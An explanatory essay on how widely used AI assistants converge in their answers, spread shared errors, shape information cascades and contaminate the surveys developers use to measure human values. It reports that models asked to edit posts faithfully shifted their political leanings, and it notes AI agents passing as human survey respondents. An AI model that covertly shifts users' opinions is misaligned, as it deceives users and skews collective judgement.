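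*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how much the substance of AI models' answers varies. The researchers asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

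Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers would be if they expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2, which they describe in their revised paper as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a tougher comparison, using answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Half of those pairs score above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent score above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do converge, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

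Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Testing this would require human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some on a small scale but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

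A human comparison exists for much simpler questions. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name any example from 12 topics, such as a city, color or flower. Two people gave the same answer 14 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for two different models and 58 percent for two runs of the same model. Switching to another company's assistant therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person.

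The theory depends most on whether models make the same mistakes, and similar metaphors and favorite cities don't prove that they do. Ballestero and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Kim and others, which found that models' answers are highly correlated when they are wrong.

Personalization should make answers less alike, but the evidence on how much is indirect. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly asked for originality in some prompts, for instance by casting the AI as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that could be matched to a single idea, the most effective of these prompts cut the share with the most common idea from 48 to about 34 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement also fell when they gave the models personas based on their human participants. Neither experiment compared the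 answers that real users receive when an assistant remembers their earlier conversations.

### A shared error in private chats

Suppose every shopkeeper asks an AI assistant how much costs will rise. They all get the same answer, θ + η, where θ is the true increase and η is an error. *Shared Private Signal and Information Aggregation* (Wang, 2026) uses the term "shared private signal" for information that is common to a group but not fully public.

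If a shopkeeper regards the AI's answer as her own research, she has no reason to think it predicts other people's prices better than her own best estimate does. She therefore gives it the Bayesian weight, α/(α + β), however much she wants to match the others. If she knows that everyone has received the same answer and that they all know this, the answer is a public signal, and she gives it the larger weight from the 2002 model. If she knows that only some of the others have received it, her weight falls between the two, as with partial publicity.

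The next table uses α = β = 1 and r = 0.75, where α is now the precision of the AI's answer. As in the basic model, the errors in people's own information are independent.

| Situation | Users' weight on the AI's answer | Squared error of the average action | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half use it and know that half do | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Everyone uses it and nobody considers that others do | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
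| Everyone uses it and this is common knowledge | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Private chats weaken the influence of higher-order expectations. The shopkeepers in the third row do as well as these two signals allow, because they don't use the AI's answer to guess what others will charge. But their average price now includes part of the AI's error, and adding more shopkeepers doesn't reduce that error. This shared error arises even when shopkeepers don't want to match others and don't know what they have heard.

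Random variation between chats doesn't solve this problem. As with the blurred announcements in Baeriswyl and Cornand's experiment, individual users' deviations cancel out in the average, but the common error remains.

Some AI output is as public as any official forecast. Social media platforms attach AI-generated labels to news stories, and everyone who sees the story sees the same label. A private answer can also become nearly public when people think about who else is asking. A trader who knows that her rivals use the same assistant can ask it what they probably asked and see roughly what they read. How often people do this is unknown, and the laboratory evidence on limited reasoning suggests that many won't.

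### Where people want to match one another

Much everyday use of AI involves little or no coordination. Someone who asks how to cook rice or solve an equation wants a correct answer regardless of what others do, so r is close to zero. It is higher when people ask what to wear to a funeral or how much to tip. Professionals such as doctors and analysts may also prefer to stay close to their colleagues' opinions, because mistakes are easier to forgive when colleagues made them too.

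Financial markets are the clearest case. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes traders who decide whether to hold on or run. A crisis happens if too many run, so each trader's best choice depends heavily on what the others do. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems with similar designs, trained on common data, make the public part of traders' information more precise relative to the private part. Traders may then coordinate on a run that the state of the financial system did not make inevitable. This goes beyond the 2002 model, which has only one equilibrium. However, Danielsson and Uthemann assume the greater weight on common information and don't measure it.

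People can also let an AI agent make the decision. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment covers this case because its models acted as players, not advisers. Players in one group could name any valid answer, those in a second were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and those in a third were rewarded for differing from one. The models were told about the reward but received no money. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

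| Players | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to incentives in the same direction as people, and they were much better at matching. When rewarded for matching, they often switched to an answer that would stand out to anyone. Asked for a positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8 percent of the time when matching wasn't rewarded and 78.8 percent of the time when it was. This is Keynes's contest without a public announcement, and the models' similarity let them coordinate as a public signal lets people coordinate.

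That similarity hurt the models' results when they had to differ. The strawberry sellers from the earlier example, who each want to avoid crowded stalls, would do badly if they all used copies of one model to choose a market. Ballestero and colleagues improved the models' results by telling them to list many answers and pick one at random, or by raising the setting that controls randomness. People did better at differing even when that setting was extreme. Agreement ranged from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Gemma3-27B, and models that reason step by step did better than the others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have less trouble.

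### How much weight AI answers carry

A widely seen signal influences people only to the extent that they rely on it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, estimated this reliance from an earlier experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true. Participants could see an AI's prediction and other people's judgments. The AI was more accurate than the participants, but the average participant gave its prediction less weight than her own impression. She still gave it as much weight as three to six other people's judgments.

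So the average participant underreacted to the AI, the opposite of what Morris and Shin feared. Most people gave the AI too little weight, but a minority gave it so much that they would follow it regardless of their own view. We can't tell from one experiment on news labels how people treat an assistant they have chosen to consult, perhaps on a subject they know nothing about.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which language models changed people's views through targeted messages or conversation. Those results show how far an AI can move people when researchers have set it up to persuade them, but they don't establish that it has the same effect when someone asks for a recipe or a summary. Small effects still matter in ordinary use because a slight lean in a popular assistant pushes all its users the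 same way, whereas persuaders on opposite sides can offset each other.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested for such a lean in an ordinary writing task. They asked nine models from five families to improve short human-written posts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and abortion, or to turn short human-written arguments on those topics into posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). In the post-improvement task, Google's Gemma model shifted posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, and the other families showed largely similar leanings. A user who switches to a different company's model may therefore find their posts shifted in much the same direction.

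The experiment measured changes in texts, so it doesn't show that readers or writers changed their minds. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what could happen if they did. In the model, an AI edits people's posts, moving the opinion in each one part of the way toward a fixed point. Each person repeatedly averages her original opinion with the opinions she sees in other people's edited posts.

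Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.5, and each person gives that original opinion a weight of 0.2 and other people's posts a weight of 0.8. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.8. The first round of editing moves posts from 0.50 to 0.53. People then adopt some of that change, the AI edits their new posts, and opinions eventually settle at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as the first. The AI has the same effect as an extra neighbor who talks to everyone and whose opinion stays at 0.8. These values are illustrative, and the example assumes that an AI edits every post and that no reader corrects for the editing.

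A company can also create a shared lean by accident. X, formerly Twitter, has a feature that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published code and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok gave supportive context more often for anti-abortion posts than for posts in favor of abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to one of X's guidelines for the model.

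### When many choices repeat one forecast

AI use also changes what people can learn from watching each other. If ten analysts recommend a stock because they read the same AI forecast, an investor may mistake their recommendations for ten independent opinions.

Suppose a stock is equally likely to be good or bad, and forecasts from an analyst's own research and from an AI are each right 70 percent of the time. The analysts decide simultaneously, so none can copy another. If they all recommend the stock, an observer who knows what share of them use the same AI should have the following confidence that it is good.

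| Share of analysts who use the AI | Three analysts agree | Ten analysts agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| Half | 84% | 97% |
| All | 70% | 70% |

Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, studies analysts who decide one after another and see earlier recommendations. Some use a common AI forecast and the rest do independent research, but nobody can see who did which. Repeated use of the forecast makes long runs of identical choices more likely, which Wang calls the echo-herding effect. Rational observers know this and give such runs less credit, which Wang calls the echo-discount effect. The result depends on how often the AI is right compared with an independent analyst.

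If the AI is less accurate than analysts' own research, its users give in to a run of contrary recommendations before independent analysts do, so nobody learns what the AI forecast. Once more than half of analysts use it, the group is more likely to settle on the wrong choice than it would be without AI. Even a few AI users make a wrong consensus more likely if people follow their own research when the evidence is evenly balanced. If people choose at random in that situation, a few AI users make a wrong consensus less likely, because skeptical observers keep following their own research for longer.

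A sufficiently accurate AI determines the consensus. If independent analysts are right 70 percent of the time, this happens once the AI is right more than 84.5 percent of the time. An AI user whose forecast contradicts the run will then break it, and the others will recognize why and follow her. The chance of a wrong consensus therefore equals the AI's error rate, whatever share of analysts use it. An AI that is 90 percent accurate leads to a wrong consensus 10 percent of the time. This is an improvement on having no AI, when analysts who follow their own research if the evidence is balanced would settle on the wrong choice about 15.5 percent of the time. Both error rates are high compared with what the analysts could achieve by voting before seeing anyone else's choice, since the majority in a large group voting on independent research would almost always be right.

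When the AI's accuracy is between 70 and 84.5 percent, improving it can make a wrong consensus more likely. When an AI user breaks a run, her forecast carries a lot of weight, but the outcome still depends on a few further independent recommendations. A slight gain in the AI's accuracy can change how many of these the group needs before it stops listening to new research. In Wang's example, where one analyst in ten uses AI, the chance of a wrong consensus jumps by about 3 percentage points at one level of accuracy and 4 at another. After each jump, the AI's accuracy has to rise by another 4 or 5 percentage points before the risk returns to its previous level.

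Wang's model assumes that a fixed share of people use a single AI and that they all receive the same forecast. It has not yet been tested against data. Lu and colleagues' model is similar, except that everyone sees the AI's prediction. If the AI is at least as accurate as a person's own impression, a fully rational first user follows it, and so does everyone after her. A thousand matching judgments then contain no more information than the prediction alone. Participants in Lu and colleagues' study gave the AI too little weight for this to happen in general, and their caution kept some independent judgment in the public record.

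Observers can discount repetition only if they can recognize it. Repetition is hard to recognize when people use AI privately, and harder when one AI summarizes another's output. *Lost Before Translation* reports five studies in which texts were passed along chains of AI systems. The texts drifted toward the same moderately confident, analytical tone and lost their hedges, quotations and attributions. A reader who finds the same claim in two such texts is unlikely to discover that it came from a single source.

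Giving people different AI signals would help keep the crowd's judgments informative. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, it did so more reliably than adding expert review. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* for AI systems that combine what people know. Local systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. Similar general-purpose models from different companies don't provide the same benefit if they make the same mistakes.

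### What people would have known without it

The case for a widely used AI is that it gives people accurate information they lacked. In the table of shopkeepers, everyone's average squared miss halves when they all use the AI privately. A more accurate AI would help them further and also reduce the error in their average action. That error is largest when the AI is exactly as precise as people's own knowledge. If the AI becomes eight times as precise, the squared error of the average falls from 0.25 to 0.10, even though people now give the AI eight-ninths of the weight in their decisions.

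AI accuracy seems to be improving. Asianet Newsable reports that GPT-5.6 Luna made 62 percent fewer factual errors than an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in tests OpenAI ran itself. Those tests don't show whether the remaining errors are the same for everyone. Before AI, many people already read the same encyclopedia, newspaper or first page of search results, so comparing AI with a population of independent researchers makes it look worse than it is.

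Whether AI helps a group often depends on what it replaces. In Wang's market model, traders can act on the common AI signal, do independent research or stay uninformed. How much an outsider can learn from the price is

(g + h)² / (g²v + n)

where g and h measure how strongly AI users and independent researchers as groups respond to their information, v is the variance of the AI's error and n is the variance of unrelated noise in the market. Suppose v and n are both 1, and h is 1 before anyone uses AI, so the price has an informativeness of 1. If previously uninformed traders adopt AI and g becomes 0.5, informativeness rises to 1.8. If AI users instead replace half of the independent research, so that g and h are both 0.5, it falls to 0.8. Wang finds that cheaper AI can make prices less informative in this way when information is already cheap enough for every trader to buy some and the AI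 is less precise than independent research.

Evidence from two investing websites fits this mixed picture. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that contributors to Seeking Alpha used AI more when information was scarce or they were writing about unfamiliar stocks. The sentiment of AI-assisted articles predicted returns, users disagreed less, and small investors' trades became more informative. The more informative trades suggest that users were not just agreeing on the same mistake. On the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, AI use followed surges of buying by small investors, and the researchers found signs that it distorted these investors' beliefs. These are associations, so differences between the two sites' users and rules may explain part of the contrast.

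## What AI influence does to measurements of human values

The companies that build AI assistants also try to find out what people want from these assistants, and use the answers to decide how later versions should behave. They are like a newspaper editor running Keynes's beauty contest who prints an authority's verdict on the faces before counting the readers' votes. If an assistant has already influenced the people who answer, its developer may mistake the assistant's leanings for public opinion.

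### How developers find out what people want

AI developers often pay people to compare answers to measure human preferences. A worker sees several replies to the same request and picks the best, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies of that kind. Users provide similar information for free when they rate a reply or complain about it. OpenAI says that user preferences and public feedback have helped it revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

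Public consultations gather opinions on rules of this sort more directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might disagree about the ideal reply. They ranked four replies to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested and postponed or rejected others.

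AI played a part in nearly every step. Participants could only choose among four replies, all written by models. The model that did the ranking had been trained on human preference data, which may explain some of its agreement with the participants. OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules, one automatic and one led by a researcher. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automatic method missed. OpenAI did not then ask the participants whether they supported the rules it had inferred.

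The same participants also rated possible criteria for a good reply, such as presenting both sides. Each person scored six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could then add her own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). The researchers warn that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's answers. Language models then removed unclear or irrelevant criteria and, for a shorter version of the dataset, merged and reworded the rest. In a follow-up with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The criteria therefore contain some information about what people like, but they only weakly predict any one person's choice.

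Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews that its AI assistant, Claude, held with 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts the interview questions, researchers refine them and check the analysis, and the results help shape how the company builds Claude. Everyone interviewed already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic acknowledges that both facts may have made the answers more positive.

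A conventional survey avoids some of these problems. Anthropic (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025 and weighted to match the population. It includes people who never use AI and records how often the others use it.

### Three ways to get the same wrong reading

Suppose a survey asks how far an assistant should go along with a user who seems to be making a mistake, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers here are only an illustration. People's own answers average 40, and the AI's position is 60. If the public weight, w, is 0.2, the survey reads

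0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44

At least three things could produce this reading of 44. Everyone's view may have moved a fifth of the way toward the AI's. People's views may instead be unchanged, but one respondent in five had an AI write her answer. Or one in five may no longer form a view on such matters and repeat what the AI told her. Individual answers might help a little in telling these apart, because the first would bring everyone's answers slightly closer together, while the other two would produce a cluster at 60. Respondents who had an AI write their answers still have views of their own, which an interviewer could ask for in person, but those who repeat what the AI told them have formed none on the matter.

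The cause of the error also determines whether it lasts. The next table shows successive survey readings. In the first two columns of readings, the developer resets the AI to match each new survey.

| Survey | Own views stay fixed, AI reset | People adopt the blended view, AI reset | People adopt the blended view, AI stays at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Second | 40.8 | 44 | 47.2 |
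| Third | 40.2 | 44 | 49.8 |
| Eventually | 40 | 44 | 60 |

If people's own views stay fixed, each new survey removes four-fifths of the remaining error, and the reading returns to 40. The same happens if one person in five pastes the AI's answer, since the other four still report their own views. If people adopt the blended view, their average has actually moved to 44 by the time the developer resets the AI to 44. The AI and the public then agree, and no later survey will show that the average was once 40. If nobody forms a view of her own, the survey measures only the AI's position.

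### Evidence of contaminated answers

The best evidence concerns answers written by AI. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans to complete a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and tab switching. The share of participants whose written answers showed signs of AI use ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific, a recruitment service for researchers, to over 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The choice of platform mattered more than survey length or requests not to use AI. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used AI.

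Other estimates fall between these extremes. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites one study in which 34 percent of participants admitted using AI, and another which estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used it when asked to summarize a text. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used an AI system that flagged an average of 30.55 percent of responses as AI-written in studies from after 2022. Such systems also flag some human writing, so the true share could be lower. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen AI-written ones, which they recognized mainly by style. About one in seven of these 44 kept the answers in their data and treated them like any others.

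Writing style may soon be little help in detecting AI survey responses. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily catch people who use AI in simple ways, but did little better than chance when an AI agent took on the character of a particular respondent and completed the whole survey. A method that combined several traces of the agents' behavior across the survey did considerably better than the best existing detector, but targeted instructions to the agent can remove individual traces.

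*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an agent Westwood built whose survey answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates his case and confuses separate risks. One of them works for the survey recruitment company Prolific and another has advised it, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their objection is still reasonable, because Westwood showed that an agent can pass for a person, not how many agents are answering surveys. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants in mid-2025, before such agents were widely available. When they tested agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

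Some participants use AI only to tidy up what they have written, which Xu and Malkin think would not affect a study's results. But in the editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models shifted the opinions in people's posts even when told to preserve their meaning. Researchers can't reliably predict such a shift by asking the model for its opinion, because the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the direction of its edits was only 0.41 across models and topics. On atheism, models' stated opinions were favorable, but their edits tended to make people's posts less favorable.

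All these estimates concern written text. Developers also rely on rankings of replies, which contain no prose for a detector to examine. If a paid worker asks an AI assistant which reply is better and submits its answer, the developer receives the AI's preference instead of hers, and only records of her computer activity could reveal this.

Evidence about opinions that AI has changed is less direct. Experiments have shown that an AI can change people's opinions, but not how much this affects a company's survey results. Comparing users with non-users can't settle this. In Anthropic's public survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all. Using AI may have reassured the daily users, or people with less to fear may have taken it up sooner. Nearly two-thirds of those who used it daily both at work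 and at home described themselves as early to try new technology, compared with 30 percent of the public.

The evidence that people have stopped forming views is even weaker. In the Claude interviews, 17 percent of interviewees worried that AI was eroding the ability to think, and just under half of those had seen it happen. Teachers were two and a half to three times as likely as the average interviewee to report seeing it, presumably in their students. In the public survey, 56 percent worried about becoming dependent on AI for thinking. About a fifth of those who worried would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

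These figures measure fears and impressions about thinking in general, not whether people still form opinions about values. To test that directly, researchers could randomly assign some people to use AI regularly, then ask everyone an unfamiliar question about values without AI at hand, and ask it again some weeks later. If regular AI use weakens the habit of forming views, the people assigned to it should be more likely than the others to have no answer or to give a different one each time.

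### An AI that trains on beliefs it has shaped

The 40–60 illustration treats the public as a single average. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues on AI systems that combine what people know, models a population of people who listen to one another as well as to an AI. Each person starts with one private reading of the state. The readings are equally accurate and their errors are independent, so the best possible estimate is their simple average. In each round, people average the beliefs of those they listen to and give some weight to the AI. Writing κ for the share of its last output that the AI retains,

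next AI output = κ × last output + (1 − κ) × average belief

The average may count some people's beliefs more heavily than others' because some groups write more or are more visible online. Acemoglu and colleagues call the weights in this average training weights. A low κ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the distance between this consensus and the best possible estimate is the learning gap.

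The model has two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members mostly listen to their own group. In this example, the majority is twice the size of the minority, and people are eight times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's original readings should have 67 percent of the influence on the consensus, but without AI they have 77 percent, because people in the majority mostly hear each other, while people in the minority also hear a good deal from the majority. The next table uses the model's formula to show the majority's share of influence on the consensus when an AI's training weights match the sizes of the groups.

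| Weight people give the AI in each round | Fast updating (κ = 0.1) | Slow updating (κ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 0.2 | 72% | 69% |
| Majority 0.05, minority 0.8 | 83% | 75% |
| Majority 0.8, minority 0.05 | 57% | 64% |

The slow AI brings the majority's influence closer to 67 percent in every row. The fast AI does harm when the minority relies on it heavily and the majority hardly uses it. It keeps learning people's current beliefs, which mostly reflect the majority's opinion, and passes them on to the minority. It then trains on the minority's changed beliefs as if they were new evidence.

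Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any choice of training weights would reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation within a given range and for every pattern of reliance on the AI. They prove that a range of choices would do so if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but practically none would if it updates faster.

This test is demanding because it includes cases where one group depends almost entirely on the AI and the other nearly ignores it. An AI that fails it can still help in ordinary cases, as the fast one does in the first row. Slow updating also has no downside in the model, because people receive no new information after the start. In the limit as κ approaches 1, the AI never changes, and the consensus is the average of what people believed before they heard from it, weighted by the training weights. The argument for slow updating in this model is therefore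 largely an argument for keeping a record of people's original beliefs.

If the majority is g times the size of the minority and both rely equally on the AI, the AI always makes learning worse once the majority's training weight exceeds g²/(g² + 1), or 80 percent for a two-to-one majority. Giving the minority extra weight can correct the imbalance, but only when segregation is moderate. The extra weight overcorrects when segregation is low, and the AI amplifies the correction when segregation is very high. Developers' consultations can have similar imbalances. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and every participant had to read English.

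To compare one global AI with several local ones, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second topic and give each group first-hand information about only one of the two. Each local AI covers one topic and trains only on the beliefs of the group that knows about it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. Local AIs do better in this setup because a global AI must use the same training weights for both topics, and weights that suit one are wrong for the other.

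This result assumes that the local AI's developer knows who is well informed. That is reasonable for a regional labor market, but each person is the best source on her own values. A local AI might then mean one for each community, trained on what its members want, and it could still feed their opinions back to them.

### When AI saves one person effort at another's expense

Acemoglu and colleagues take people's reliance on AI as given. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) let people choose whether to use it. In their model, two people work on something together, and each can do her share, have an AI do it, or do nothing. The AI saves effort, but the more widely it is used, the more it trains on its own output and the worse its work gets. Computer scientists call this decline model collapse.

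In one example, doing a share by hand takes 2 units of effort and adds 2.25 to what each partner receives. Having an AI do it takes 1.5 units. The population settles where half the people use AI, and at that point an AI-made share adds 1.75 for each partner. An AI user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in benefit, so she has no reason to switch back. Her partner also loses 0.5 but saves no effort from her choice. Average welfare is 2.25, compared with 2.5 if AI did not exist.

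Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would do the task without it and collapse is strong enough that some continue to do it by hand. If people would otherwise not do the task at all, AI raises welfare, even if its output gets much worse. If people would do the task without AI but collapse is weak, AI takes over completely, and welfare falls only if the loss in quality is larger than the saving in effort. Baumann and colleagues assume the strength of collapse in their model and do not estimate it from data.

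The model does not fit survey answers well. In the model, AI work is a somewhat poorer version of human work, but an AI's answer to a question about what someone wants may contain no information about that person. Under the model's assumption, having an AI answer for survey participants should be an improvement, since, as Xu and Malkin point out, people who take part in scientific surveys gain nothing directly except their pay, and many would not bother without it.

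The model's treatment of habit applies more readily. In the model, people who get used to using AI for routine tasks also use it where it does harm. Someone who lets an assistant write her routine emails may also have it fill out an opinion survey without thinking much about it.

### Where the comparison with a central bank fails

When shopkeepers disagree about how much costs will rise, at least some of them are wrong, and their errors cancel in the average. But people who disagree about how an assistant should discuss abortion may each be reporting their values accurately, so there may be no single θ for the average to approach. Hitzig and colleagues say of their own scores that when people's preferences conflict, any combined score is a compromise, and a model that falls short of it has not necessarily failed.

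A developer therefore needs to know how opinions are distributed, and the average can hide damage to that distribution. Suppose half the population is at 20 on an opinion scale and half is at 60, and an AI at 40 moves everyone a fifth of the way toward its position. The average stays at 40, but the two halves are now at 24 and 56. A survey that reported only the average would show no influence, even though the gap between the halves had shrunk by a fifth. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best possible estimate gives everyone equal weight because everyone's information is equally accurate, but giving equal weight to everyone's values is a political principle that needs a different defense.

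A changed view may also be a better one. Someone who moves from 40 to 44 may have learned from the AI how often users regret decisions that assistants help them make, and resetting her answer to 40 would discard what she learned. OpenAI lists lack of time for deliberation as a limitation of its study, because participants judged replies without weighing one principle against another. The earlier answer is therefore not necessarily the authentic one. Developers would need to know whether people would still hold the new view after hearing someone else argue against it.

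Central banks can also check their forecasts against the inflation rate, which statisticians publish a few months later, so a bank that misread the economy will find out. An AI developer will never have a comparable figure for people's values, so it may not discover that it misread them.

### What the safeguards recover and cost

A measurement taken before people have used AI would recover the 40 in the illustration. But it can't be repeated, and it becomes less useful as people change their minds for other reasons or new questions come up. It is also too late to take one for the public as a whole. Anthropic treats its YouGov survey as a baseline for later ones, but the fieldwork took place three years after ChatGPT's release, and about 6 percent of respondents already used AI every day both at work and at home. Comparing later surveys with this one can reveal only changes in opinion since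 the fieldwork.

Researchers can still take an easier measurement for each new question by asking people what they think before showing them any AI-written text. OpenAI's participants saw four AI-written replies and then the ready-made criteria before they could write their own. Reversing the order would take participants a little more time and give the developer answers that are harder to compare.

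Researchers could measure the AI's influence directly by randomly choosing some people to go without AI for months and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 20 points, a study needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point shift. That is a modest number, but persuading people to give up AI would be expensive, and some would use it anyway. Even those who complied would still read AI-edited posts and talk to people who use AI, so the comparison would understate its influence.

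A third group could read a balanced, human-written summary of the facts. If its answers changed as much as the AI users' answers, better information would be a likely explanation for the change. Researchers already use random assignment in short persuasion experiments, but neither OpenAI's consultation nor Anthropic's two exercises had a randomly assigned unexposed group.

With records of who had discussed an issue with an AI and what it told them, a developer could estimate w and subtract the AI's share from the survey reading, as a central bank can with its own forecast. The records would also help the developer distinguish answers pasted from an AI from views that an AI had changed. So far, such records are partial. The YouGov survey recorded how often people used AI but not what it said to them, and Xu and Malkin's keystroke data cover only the minutes people spent on the survey.

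Fuller records would link people's private conversations with AI to their opinions on contested subjects. Only 15 percent of Americans in the YouGov survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so many would probably refuse to share theirs, and those who agreed might not be typical. Even with complete records, researchers would still need random assignment, because people choose how much to use AI and what to ask it.

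Slower updating keeps an AI near its starting point for longer, whether that point is good or bad. Acemoglu and colleagues' AI starts with a reading of what people believed before they heard from it, so the longer it keeps that reading, the better. In the 40–60 illustration, the AI starts at 60, which did not come from the public. If people adopt the blended view and the developer moves the AI only halfway to each new reading, opinion settles at 46.7, further from 40 than the 44 that results from a full reset. A slow AI would also lag behind when people changed their minds for good reasons. None of the value measurements described here tested how the speed of updating affects people's answers.

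Several independent systems could offset one another's influence. If half the public consulted an AI at 60 and the other half one at 20, the average would stay at 40, although individual views would still shift. Developers could also compare the users of different systems to learn where each one leans, as long as people did not choose a system because it already agreed with them. Several companies already offer assistants, but their models often give the same answers and lean the same way on contested topics, and comparing them can't reveal a lean they all share. Making them more independent would probably require training them on material from different groups of people, so each would lose some of the breadth that makes a general assistant useful.
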